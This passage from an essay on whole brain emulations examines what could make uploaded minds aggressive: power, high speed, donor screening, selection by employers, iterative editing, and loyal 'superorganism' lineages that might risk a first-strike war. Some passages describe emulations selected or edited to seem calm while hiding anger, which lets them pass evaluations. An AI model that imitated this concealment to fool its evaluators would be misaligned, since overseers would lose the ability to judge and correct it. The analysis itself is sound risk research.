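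High speed would also separate an emulation from biological people. If the teacher's emulation slowed down to have dinner with her brother every Sunday but ran 1,000 times faster the rest of the week, about 19 years would pass for her between dinners. She might still love him, but few attachments survive such long gaps, and attachment to particular people is much of what stops people from harming others.

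An operator could avoid most of this by running her at human speed, but that would give up the speed that makes fast emulations valuable. The operator could instead retire her after a few subjective decades and start again from an earlier saved state, but that would discard everything she had learned since the save. A firm that did neither could get far more work out of its emulations.

### Power

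Experiments can test whether power changes people, though only with small amounts of it. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people play a game in which a leader decided how to pay a group. Leaders could take more for themselves, but this reduced the group's total earnings. In a first experiment with 478 participants, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had three followers rather than one, and when they had a wider range of options.

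A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over several rounds. People who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them. Leaders with both high power and high testosterone were the most corrupt. Testosterone is only very weakly linked to aggression in general, so this result, which comes from a single study, suggests that it may matter more when someone has power over others.

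In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that the effect of feeling powerful depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how important being moral is to their sense of self. Some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, but if the group took too many, everyone lost. People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Those who had recalled power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak, but only about 5.5 if it was strong. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern.

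The teacher might be among those whom power makes more considerate, but Bendahan and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on a donor's honesty. DeCelles and colleagues asked people to recall having power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave them control over other people's money, which is closer to what a powerful emulation would have.

Studies that try to make people feel powerful have also often failed to replicate. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project with more than 3,000 participants, did not reproduce a well-known finding that people who recall having power become worse at taking another person's perspective. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive pose raised testosterone and made people take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015, the pose made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or behaviour.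 The 1971 Stanford prison experiment, the most famous evidence that power makes people cruel, is also unreliable. The historian Thibault Le Texier showed in 2019 that the organisers had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners.

None of these failures directly refutes Bendahan's result, but it still needs independent replication. The leaders in his study took money from people who could do nothing about it. That resembles proactive aggression in motive but is less severe, since they attacked no one.

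There is also a theoretical reason to expect power to matter, which some people who write about uploads consider more important than the experiments. Optimists sometimes argue that intelligent minds will cooperate because cooperation pays. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let R be what each player earns per round when both cooperate, T what a player earns by betraying someone who cooperates, and P what each earns when both betray. If a betrayal ends cooperation for good, a selfish player does better by cooperating as long as the chance of another round, δ, satisfies

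δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a selfish player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%. But the formula applies only if the victim can retaliate. If the stronger player can defect while forcing the weaker one to keep cooperating, it gets 5 in every round instead of 3, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, however likely another round is.

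If our ancestors often faced such choices, evolution may have given people a tendency to exploit others when they can do so safely. The teacher might have this tendency without knowing it, like the magistrate who had always had a court of appeal above her. The experiments on power test this idea and so far give it only moderate support. They also compare leaders who have one follower with leaders who have three, while an emulation in charge of a data centre might have a million.

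### Private servers

The emulation might also be the one without power. In the 2025 debate, the supporter said he would want to live in a world of competing emulations. A critic answered that some people enjoy having power over others, and could fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone finding out.

Governments could inspect the servers, but the critic doubted that they would keep doing so. In his view, democracies protect their citizens partly because citizens could rise up against a government that didn't. Emulations on a private server could not rise up, so over time the law would serve those with influence over the government, such as the servers' owners. He argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever.

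The supporter replied that nobody can predict in detail what such a world would be like. He hoped to be one of the first emulations and to help shape the culture, laws and technology while they were still new. If uploading began to look practical, he expected people to put a huge amount of thought into planning for it. He also wanted to start with more than ten people and eventually include perhaps everyone, so that if some turned out to be cruel, the rest could band together and enforce the rules, as people do now. He accepted that such a society would be very hard to govern because abuse could happen on a far larger scale, though surveillance might be easier.

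The critic has the stronger argument, although his claim about history is too general to show how often abuse would occur. Adults' rights depend on citizens' power, but children and animals have some legal protection even though they can't rebel. That protection is uneven, as the supporter conceded in noting that laws against animal cruelty coexist with factory farming. It also depends on someone noticing the abuse, and nobody outside a private server would hear it as neighbours may hear a child crying.

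The supporter's plan also depends on the first emulations staying careful while they hold more power than anyone after them. If power changes people, they would be the most exposed to that effect. Starting with a group is a sensible safeguard because its members could watch one another, but they could not restrain the owner of a hidden server.

If an emulation were abused on a private server, the aggressor would at first be the server's owner, whether a biological human or another emulation. But a mild person who had spent subjective decades as a victim might not stay mild, even if she was never in a position to revolt.

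### Which changes come with the technology

A decent operator could give the teacher's emulation a comfortable body, company and a life at human speed. Any harm from isolation or a bad body would therefore come from how people chose to run emulations. Inspectors could check for such harm, as they do in prisons. They could, for example, require operators to log every emulation's speed and contacts, and to pause any that would otherwise be left alone.

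High speed is harder to prevent. Any one operator can choose not to run emulations fast, but others still could, and a ban would work only if inspectors could find the hardware.

Running a mind on a computer gives whoever controls the hardware power over that mind. Encryption might one day stop an owner from reading or editing the emulation's mind, but it could not stop the owner from switching off the computer. Laws could divide that control, for instance by requiring several independent organisations to hold backups and two of them to agree before anyone deletes a file. If the emulation controlled its own hardware, it would be safe from an owner, but nobody could stop it if its temper changed.

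## How the choice of donors and later selection would shape aggression

If life as an emulation made the schoolteacher cruel, her employer could delete her, restore an earlier save, or switch to copies of somebody else. People would make choices like this all the time as they decided whom to scan, which emulations to copy, and which edited versions to keep. Depending on what they wanted, their choices could make emulations much gentler or much more violent than the population the donors came from.

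### Whom to scan

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Yana Feygin, Kelly Morris and Roman Yampolskiy say the first donor should be passive and averse to conflict, with a habit of helping others and a hopeful view of humanity. They describe the donor's motives using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Their ideal donor cares a lot about achievement, novelty, independence and other people's welfare, but not much about tradition or power (status and control over people and resources). They would exclude anyone with a conviction for violent crime, a serious brain injury, or a diagnosis such as antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder.

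Volunteers would have to be between 21 and 65. They would write a short essay on why they were applying, then take personality tests that the researchers had made a bit long and tedious to put off anyone who wasn't very interested. The finalists would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. This last stage is probably the most useful, because few people can fake a good temper for months while living with others.

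Some of the criteria conflict. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with similar ones next to each other. Achievement is next to power and roughly opposite concern for others, so people who care a lot about achievement tend to care about power too, and the ideal donor would be rare. The list also omits conformity, which in Schwartz's scheme includes holding back impulses that would hurt other people. A passive emulation would seldom start a fight, but it might do whatever a violent operator told it to.

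A bigger problem is who would volunteer. Scanning with present methods would destroy the donor's brain. The research team would have access to the donor's memories, and Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy warn that opponents of artificial life might attack the donor. The main reward they propose is a form of immortality. A contented person with a happy family and no interest in power has little reason to accept. The offer might appeal more to people who are dying, or who badly want to be the first of a new kind of being. The most determined of these applicants would be the ones who got through the tedious tests, and they may not be the gentlest.

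Hanson suggested in his Extropy essay that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies are stored frozen, if legal permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. These patients can't take a personality test or spend six months in a shared house, so the project would have to rely on records and relatives to assess them.

Even with willing and living applicants, screening has limits. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the project picks the one with the highest score for gentleness. If scores follow a bell curve, that person will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. But if the scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual gentleness, the person chosen will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations gentler than the other applicants. That is gentler than about 95% of them, so screening is well worth doing, but there would still be about a 3% chance that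 the person chosen was more aggressive than the average applicant.

All of this assumes that the sponsor wants a gentle donor. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy fear that armies will use emulations to make wars bloodier, but they also say that the choice of donor should depend partly on the emulation's "end use". They are referring to skills, and would like the first donor to be an experienced AI researcher who understands the risks. But an army could apply the same principle to choose someone who will kill on orders. The criteria are good advice for a sponsor who wants a peaceful emulation, but they would not prevent another sponsor from choosing an aggressive donor.

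### Whom to copy

Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, because the early ones would have more experience and a proven record. If he is right, the population's aggression would depend heavily on who those few donors were. In the earlier illustration, one person in a hundred has a high propensity to kill. A project that picked 36 donors at random would then have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.99^36) of including at least one such person. If employers copied all 36 equally, each such donor's copies would make up nearly 3% of the population.

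Employers would not copy all uploads equally. Hanson, who later expanded his ideas into the book *The Age of Em*, expected employers to favour capable people who will work for low wages and who value life even when it is hard. He advised anyone hoping to become a much-copied upload to ask whether they could learn new skills quickly and get along with people like themselves. Such selection should reduce reactive aggression at work.

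Selection should also remove one of the strongest motives for attacking an operator, the fear of deletion. Hanson expected evolution to favour emulations that don't much mind being deleted if another copy survives, because they will take gambles that pay off for their lineage but usually fail for the individual copy. Such an emulation has little reason to panic when its operator is about to delete it, but threats of deletion would not deter it much either.

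Hanson also expected investors to look for people with "extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Pliable workers would be easy to make peaceful, but a different employer could make them violent just as easily.

In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion from a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, participants argued about whether competition would breed workers who like servitude. One thought that employers would mostly need people willing to make copies who earn low wages, and that if many people are willing, finding them takes little selection. Most other traits, including temper, would then stay roughly as they were in the donors who got the work. Another replied that in such a poor economy, employers could also find people who would agree to extensive changes to their minds.

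The most worrying possibility is that employers would favour ruthless people without meaning to. Many people believe that companies already do this when they choose their leaders. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) tested this belief in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* by combining 92 samples. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders and moderately less likely to inspire others. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective, while women with them were less effective and about as likely as other women to become leaders.

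In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms add that a moderate level of these traits may be best for a leader, because some boldness helps with hard decisions. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of workplace research, likewise links boldness to effective leadership and other psychopathic traits to abusive supervision. It notes that studies of psychopathy at work are few and conflicting, and that most research on such traits relies on what people report about themselves.

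Even a weak correlation between psychopathic traits and what employers look for can matter when employers are very selective. If the correlation were 0.1 and employers copied only the best person in 1,000, that person would on average be about a third of a standard deviation above the population mean in psychopathic traits. This shift is small, but it would double the chance that the person is more than two standard deviations above the mean, from 2.3% to 4.6%. Employers would then make many copies of any such person they chose.

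Emulations might escape this bias, because an employer could run a trial copy for a subjective year and measure what it achieved. Human managers often promote people after a few interviews. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, a recent meta-analysis linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may therefore impress those who hand out jobs more than those who work beside them. If psychopathic leaders are slightly worse at the job, as Landay and colleagues found overall, year-long trials should count slightly against them. But the employer would need to measure the right thing, which is often not a person's own output.

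### Judging the worker or the team

The clearest evidence comes from hens. Hens that share a cage often peck one another to death, and farmers trim their beaks to prevent it. A hen may survive because she pecks the others. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* explains that the usual methods of breeding for survival can backfire because they ignore a hen's effect on her cage mates.

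Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead selected whole families. Starting in 1982, he housed each family of White Leghorn hens in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. Egg production rose from 91 to 237 a year for each hen he started with, partly because the hens lived longer and partly because living hens laid more often.

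For comparison, Muir kept unselected hens in individual cages, where no other hen could peck them, and 9.1% of them died in a year. By the sixth generation, sharing a cage was about as safe as living alone. The comparison would have been more reliable if he had also kept unselected hens in shared cages, since conditions can change from year to year. But the fall in deaths from 68% to 8.8% is too large to be explained by a few good years.

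Muir's experiment did not include hens selected for their own output, but in 2005 he reported a more direct comparison. He bred two lines of Japanese quail for body weight over 23 rounds. In one line he considered only how a bird's genes affected its own growth, and in the other he also considered how they affected its cage mates. The first line got no heavier and its death rate rose, while the second got heavier without more deaths. Something similar happens even in species whose members can't bully each other. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments on the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of a small plant, in which choosing the best groups worked but choosing the best individuals did not. The beetle groups were random, so group selection can work even when the members aren't relatives.

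For example, suppose nine emulations share an office, and each normally produces 100 units of work a day. One begins to bully the others, which raises his own output by 10 units and lowers each colleague's by 5. He now produces 110 units and they produce 95 each. The team's total falls from 900 to 870, but an employer who copies the most productive worker will copy the bully. Nine copies of him would bully one another and produce only 70 units each (100 + 10 − 8 × 5), or 630 in total.

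In a team of n, bullying increases the total only if

b > (n − 1)c,

but it puts the bully ahead of his colleagues whenever b > −c. He could therefore come first while doing less work than before, as long as he set everyone else back further.

An employer who understood this would copy whole teams. Hanson imagined "team families", made by copying a group of people who work well together. He also suggested that lenders might refuse a loan to any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. A similar rule for violence would resemble Muir's method. If one member attacked someone, the whole family would lose business, so violent families would shrink.

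But Muir's hens could affect only the hens in their own cage. A team of emulations might also raise its output by sabotaging another team or cheating biological people outside the firm. Employers who rewarded teams for their results would then select for harmony within the team and aggression toward outsiders.

### Tame towards whom?

In the 1950s the Soviet scientists Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the first foxes were fearful or aggressive when a person reached towards them with a gloved hand, but a few were calmer and more curious. The experimenters bred from about the tamest 10% in each generation, and within several generations most of the foxes approached people willingly.

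The experimenters also bred the most aggressive foxes together, *Fear and Foxes* recounts, and avoided inbreeding in both lines. More than 50 generations later, the two populations differ sharply. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the tame foxes as eager for human contact and the others as aggressive and hard to handle. It also found that both lines still have plenty of genetic diversity. Researchers in Novosibirsk later repeated the approach with minks and grey rats, as *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* reports.

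Farmers had already been breeding the foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* reports that the farmers had selected for docility. So Belyaev and Trut may have started from foxes that were easier to tame than wild ones. Still, the two lines show that much the same procedure, applied to the same species, can produce either tame or aggressive animals.

The experiment measured how foxes treated people, though, not how they treated other foxes. An employer, similarly, would mostly notice how an emulation treated the employer. After many rounds of copying the most agreeable workers, a firm might have emulations that never raised their voices to a manager but were vicious to one another, or to anyone the manager told them to attack. Armies already value soldiers who are gentle with their officers but dangerous to the enemy.

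The tame foxes also have lower blood levels of the stress hormone ACTH and of cortisol, whose release ACTH triggers. This suggests that they attack less because people frighten them less. If so, selecting emulations in the same way would mostly reduce reactive aggression and do little to reduce planned attacks.

### How copying differs from breeding

Selective breeding acts only on the part of a trait that offspring inherit. Suppose that a third of the differences in tameness between foxes is heritable. The tamest 10% would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but their cubs would average only about 0.6 above it. Copies of the tamest 10% of emulations would keep the full 1.75. An employer could also copy the single tamest person out of a million, who would be almost five standard deviations above the mean. A fox breeder would need about eight generations to get that far.

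However, copying alone can't produce an emulation gentler than the gentlest donor. Breeding mixes the genes of two parents, so some cubs are tamer than either, but a copied emulation starts out exactly as tame as the original. Someone would have to change it, through experience or editing, to make it gentler.

Copies also inherit far more than genes. If a hen pecks her neighbours because she is overcrowded, her chicks don't inherit the habit. But an emulation copied the day after a bitter quarrel would pass on the grudge as well as the temper. An operator could instead keep copying a well-rested state, much as OpenMind does with Emma. Selection among emulations could therefore act on moods and memories, which animal breeders can't select for.

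An employer could not pick an emulation's traits separately, as breeders can over enough generations. To get the skill of a brilliant but vindictive engineer, the employer would have to accept his vindictiveness too. If his skill were valuable enough, there could soon be a million copies of him with both traits.

Perhaps the most important difference is that emulations, unlike hens, would know why some of them were kept and others rejected, and could behave accordingly. Muir could trust his figures because they measured survival, which hens can't fake. A firm that tried to copy only calm workers would also get some who were good at seeming calm, and these might include the people most capable of planned aggression.

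### Keeping the edits that work

Editing would remove the limit that copying imposes. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable endpoint. One reason is that if human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what people can, emulated researchers could design it faster. Another is that people would start changing the emulations. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can alter one part without affecting others. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and people could likewise try variations in an emulation's brain or education. When one worked, they could copy it at once to all their hardware.

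For example, an engineer who wanted a calmer emulation could make 1,000 versions of it with small random changes, such as in how strongly serotonin acts in each brain region. She would put each version through the same subjective month of interruptions and insults, keep the calmest, and repeat the process with that one. If such changes typically shift temper by a tenth of a standard deviation, the calmest of the 1,000 would be about a third of a standard deviation calmer than the version it was made from. After ten rounds, the emulation would be more than three standard deviations calmer than the original, if the effects added up and the test measured temper accurately. At a speed-up of 1,000, and with enough hardware to run every version at once, ten rounds would take just over seven hours. Ten generations of foxes take about ten years, because foxes breed once a year.

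The engineer could go just as far in the other direction by keeping the angriest version each time. Hanson wrote in 1994 that someone might change uploads' values by combining crude methods, such as drugs or even torture, with the ability to rerun an experiment from the same starting point. He did not recommend this, and suspected that ordinary people vary enough for employers to find what they want without it. That may be true for employers who want cheap lawyers, but a government that wants soldiers with no conscience may have more reason to use these methods, because such people are rare and tend to be bad at following orders.

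The calm version might be harder to make than the angry one, because there are probably more ways to break restraint than to improve it. An edit that made the emulation better at hiding anger would also pass the engineer's test as easily as one that made it less angry. After ten rounds, she might not be able to tell from the scores whether the emulation had become very calm or very good at hiding its anger.

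Edits could have side effects too. The tame foxes also developed floppy ears and began to mate outside the usual season. An engineer who weakened an emulation's anger might also weaken its willingness to stand up for a bullied colleague or to refuse a cruel order. Salamon herself said that brains can become "inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

She nevertheless thought that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, partly because the same tools allow unusual control. An operator could test an emulation repeatedly, then give it a narrow role in which its behaviour was predictable. A country four years ahead in an arms race could run its emulations 1,000 times faster than people and gain 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. But this would work only if the country chose to use its lead for safety and its emulations stayed trustworthy throughout. Salamon also said that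 "Big Brother" could restore people from disk to hold their goals in place. Those goals might not be peaceful.

Bostrom raised a different worry in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. As Salamon describes it, Bostrom imagined a world in which people can engineer job skills separately from the parts of the mind that usually accompany them. The workforce could become violent or heartless without anyone wanting that, because each firm drops whatever doesn't help with the work, and firms that keep more of the human mind go out of business.

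This process would probably remove much of the rage, jealousy and wounded pride that waste working time. But it might also remove affection and guilt, since an emulation that misses its children works less, and one that feels guilty about a rival's ruin may hold back. The result might closely resemble the agent without social drives that Byrnes describes. Competition would keep such an agent peaceful only where violence was unprofitable.

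One participant in the *Superintelligence* discussion doubted that competition would go so far, arguing that ethical values such as fairness help people to coordinate and so avoid sacrificing what they all care about. Firms sometimes accept rules that cost them money, such as bans on child labour, when the law binds their competitors too. A law against removing compassion could work in the same way, but it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to know what compassion looks like in an emulation's file, while they can easily see children working in a factory.

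## How copies would treat one another and rival lineages

If two copies of the schoolteacher woke up on the same morning, both would remember her husband, savings and classroom, but there would be only one of each. They might share all three, or each might feel that the other was stealing her life.

How copies of the same donor treat one another would affect everyone outside their lineage. If copies quarrel as much as other people do, a lineage of a million would be no more united than a large city. But if they would die for one another, the lineage could raise an army without deserters, and outsiders would have reason to worry.

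### Twins, lookalikes and clever friends

Identical twins are the closest thing we have to copies of a person. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins cooperated with each other more than fraternal twins did, according to *Social development of twins*, and the two types also differed in how steadily they cooperated over time.

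Shared genes may not be the direct reason. Segal (2017) says in *Twin Spouses and Unrelated Look-Alikes* that identical twins are on average socially closer than fraternal twins, and people tend to treat those they are close to better. The teacher's copies would be more alike than any twins, because they would share her memories and habits as well as her genes. But they would lack the decades of practice that adult twins have had at dealing with each other, and unlike twins, they would begin with claims to the same spouse and bank accounts.

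Being alike can also cause quarrels. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* reports a study in which twins aged 7 to 9 pulled on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns at winning, fraternal pairs competed more than identical pairs, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both twins, identical pairs competed markedly more. They didn't need to compete for marbles, but they competed over who got which end of the apparatus.

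Even a superficial likeness can increase trust. In *Facial resemblance enhances trust*, DeBruine (2002) had people play a game for money with partners they knew only from photographs, some of which she had altered to resemble the player. Players more often trusted partners who looked like them, but when a partner had trusted them, they betrayed lookalikes about as often as anyone else. Although these players thought their partners were strangers, and copies would have much more in common than a face, the result suggests that copies might trust one another more than their behavior warrants.

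Copies might also cooperate without any affection, because each knows how the other reasons. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes testing a version of this idea on twenty friends in 1983. Each friend sent him a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which he matched against the choice of each of the other nineteen. In each match, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would earn $57 in total if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

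Hofstadter argued that people who reason correctly reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Twenty rational people in identical positions should therefore make the same choice, and they should cooperate, because each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He expected most of his friends to see this, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the six cooperated for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

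The friends had different brains, and some of them pointed out that their choice could not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter's argument is more plausible for copies. If the teacher plays one round against her copy for the same payoffs, let m be the chance that the copy chooses as she does. She can expect 3m dollars if she cooperates and m + 5(1 − m) dollars if she defects, so cooperating looks better when

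m > 5/7,

or about 71%. Two copies that an operator restored from the same file a minute ago, in identical rooms, would probably match far more often than that. After twenty years in different jobs, they might not.

Decision theorists disagree about whether she should take m into account. Her choice is good evidence of her copy's choice but doesn't cause it. Someone who cares only about what her choice can cause will defect against a copy as readily as against a stranger. Her copies will inherit that attitude, so they will defect against each other and get a dollar each.

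Knowing how a copy thinks can make betrayal more tempting. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then defected because he calculated that he would earn about three times as much as by cooperating. A copy could use her own mind to predict another copy more accurately than Buresh predicted his friends, and exploit the other copy in the same way.

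Fear can also break up a group that has every reason to cooperate. Another friend, Bob Wolf, imagined twenty people who each sit alone with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter saw that a slight doubt about the others grows once you realise that they must be having it too, and he called this "reverberant doubt". If each of the other nineteen presses independently with probability p, holding back pays only if

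1,000 × (1 − p)^19 > 100,

which requires p to be below about 11%. With 1,000 players, the limit is about 0.2%. A lineage in which any member could delete all the others would be in a similar position. One copy might strike because she feared that another was about to, and she would know that the others were capable of thinking the same.

### What the copies have to divide

A person who is about to be copied could settle many disputes between her copies in advance, because she does not yet have a reason to favour either one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines a person, A, who cares only about her future selves and creates two copies, B and C. If A cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, and she may train them to do so.

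The teacher could also agree in advance to let a coin toss decide which copy goes home to her husband. But the loser would remember agreeing and still want to go home. Hofstadter considered a similar problem, in which twenty people want a prize that only one of them can claim. He imagined a button that rolls a die and immediately acts on the result, so that nobody can back out. An operator could do something similar by giving the winning copy the only set of passwords before either copy wakes up.

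Later disagreements would be harder to plan for. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Robin Hanson expects copies to feel that they are the same person when they split up to carry out a shared plan, but to see themselves more as different people when they openly disagree. He therefore expects lineages to discourage open disagreement and to emphasise early memories, which all their members share. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) also suggests allowing only one member of a lineage into each social setting, to keep relationships simple.

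Keeping copies apart might also reduce envy. Segal quotes a fraternal twin who loved his brother but always resented people asking which of them was smarter, better looking or luckier with women. She adds that an identical twin could say the same. The comparison would be worse for a copy who lost a promotion to another copy, because she couldn't attribute the loss to the winner's greater talent.

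Copies would probably cooperate better than strangers, at least at first. But the fact that people cooperate in games for a few dollars doesn't show that copies would die for one another.

### Why loyal copies might win

Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, lineages whose members *are* willing to die for one another.

Hanson's argument begins with productivity. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they have to sleep. An operator could save an emulation when it is working at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A worker who is on duty 8 hours a day, at an average of 70% of her best, does the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work. Hardware that ran one fresh copy after another could do nearly 24, or about four times as much. Hanson himself estimates that copies lasting a day or less would cut costs by a factor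 of two or three.

This would mean deleting enormous numbers of copies. Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to try to escape deletion, whereas members of a superorganism would accept it willingly. He also thinks a superorganism could improve its members faster by training many copies in different ways and keeping only the best. Some improvements might work only on emulations of the same donor, which would increase the lineage's lead over its rivals.

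A lineage could test the loyalty of a saved state before relying on it, by putting copies through psychological tests and staged temptations and by examining the running software directly. If the state passed, every new copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties, but members could agree to be deleted after a short time, before they had changed much. The lineage could then produce any number of police officers, officials or soldiers who wanted the same things.

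Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion if other copies survived. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third said, or leaned towards saying, that the person survives, and slightly fewer said that the person dies. Shulman points out that this case is easier to accept than deletion in favour of a sibling copy, because the new body has all the old one's memories. But someone could also accept deletion for the sake of a cause. A soldier who is willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life afterwards.

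Finally, the market would spread these attitudes. Copying would push wages down to little more than the rent on an emulation's hardware. A lineage that got even a little more work from the same machine could then outbid its rivals for hardware, and rivals who depended on their wages could no longer pay to keep running. A government could forbid this, but Shulman expects a country that allowed it to outgrow the others, perhaps within weeks or months, and then to prevail through influence or force.

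### A war that a superorganism could afford

Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first. The victim's retaliation would still kill 90% of the attacker's people. If those people care mostly about their own lives, a 90% chance of death gives them strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, according to Shulman, the loss would be no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members. It could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

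To recover its numbers, the attacker would need to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). If its population doubled every three weeks, roughly the pace Shulman considers possible for an economy of emulations, it would be back to its old size in about ten weeks. The attack would be proactive aggression on a huge scale, and it would not require anyone to feel angry.

The example depends on there being only two powers. Suppose a third lineage, as large as the attacker before the war, stays out of it and keeps growing at the same rate. By the time the attacker has recovered, the third lineage is ten times its size, and the attacker will never catch up unless it grows faster. A superorganism that cared about its long-term influence would therefore have a strong reason not to attack if another lineage would stay out of the war.

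Backups also make complete destruction harder, since the attacker would have to find every one. And if the strike did destroy everything the victim owned, the attacker might have few spoils to rebuild with.

So a superorganism would not attack as casually as the example suggests. But threats to kill its members would probably deter it much less than they would deter a human population. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten its hardware, its share of the economy or its saved states.

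### Loyalty, learning and contracts

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), that coordination can be very valuable even if shared values are not the best way to achieve it. He wrote that successful species and organisations enforce shared values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. Even copies with identical values could coordinate poorly, since two who would both die for their lineage could still disagree about whether to start a war.

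One commenter on the post added that it matters what the values are, since a million copies who each put themselves first would have the same values but function very poorly as a superorganism.

Hanson also argued that frequent resetting would slow innovation. If one copy spends a year learning tax law and another spends it learning to design bridges, merging them into a mind that can do both may be hard. A lineage that keeps only one version must choose whichever is best on average, and that version may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also doubted that loyalty could be perfected. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, so he expected that making minds even more loyal would have drawbacks, such as less agile thinking.

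Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains more easily. A copy could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer support itself. Farmers faced similar terms for centuries, since they starved if their land didn't yield enough food. Some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully would still be necessary, but Hanson thought much less than Shulman's scheme needs. Lineages would want property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would take little extra effort.

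These objections weaken the productivity step in Shulman's argument least. Hanson himself later predicted in *The Age of Em* that copies that last less than a day would do most of the work. But employers could get the productivity benefit from copies that merely accept that they will end and need not be devoted to the lineage. If a copy changed its mind, the owner of the hardware could switch it off.

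The argument that resetting keeps workers' loyalties fixed holds for some jobs. Resetting erases what a worker has learned, which matters a lot for an engineer but little for a guard who watches a door for an hour. Guards, censors and soldiers on simple missions are therefore among the easiest workers to keep loyal by resetting, and unfortunately they are also the workers a violent ruler would most want to keep loyal. Resetting would work less well in a long war, because an army that forgot each day's fighting could not adapt to its enemy.

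Shulman's last step, that competition would leave superorganisms in control of most of the world, is the weakest. He shows that they would have some advantages over selfish individuals working alone. But they would also have to outcompete firms that use contracts and let their workers learn, and he doesn't estimate how they would fare. Hanson concedes that many workers may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate "a bit better", but he sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation.

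His alternative is less helpful for preventing war, though. Contracts work because courts enforce them or because breaking them damages a reputation, and two rival powers may have no court that both obey. If even one large power consisted mainly of copies who didn't fear deletion, its neighbours would have to take the risk of a surprise attack seriously, however common such copies were in the emulation economy as a whole.

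### Lineages in Hanson's future

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people. He expects copies of the same person to trust their lineage more than we trust our families or even our identical twins. In the passages that Caplan quotes, a copy can turn to perhaps billions of "super-twins" for help, and feels like an expatriate among copies of other people. The 1,000 main lineages know one another very well and discriminate against less common ones.

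Hanson also expects people to guard against the feuds this could cause. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he argues that industrial societies had to weaken family clans because clans kept people from moving, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. Copies have even stronger reasons than relatives to favour one another, so he expects firms and cities to watch closely for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one lineage.

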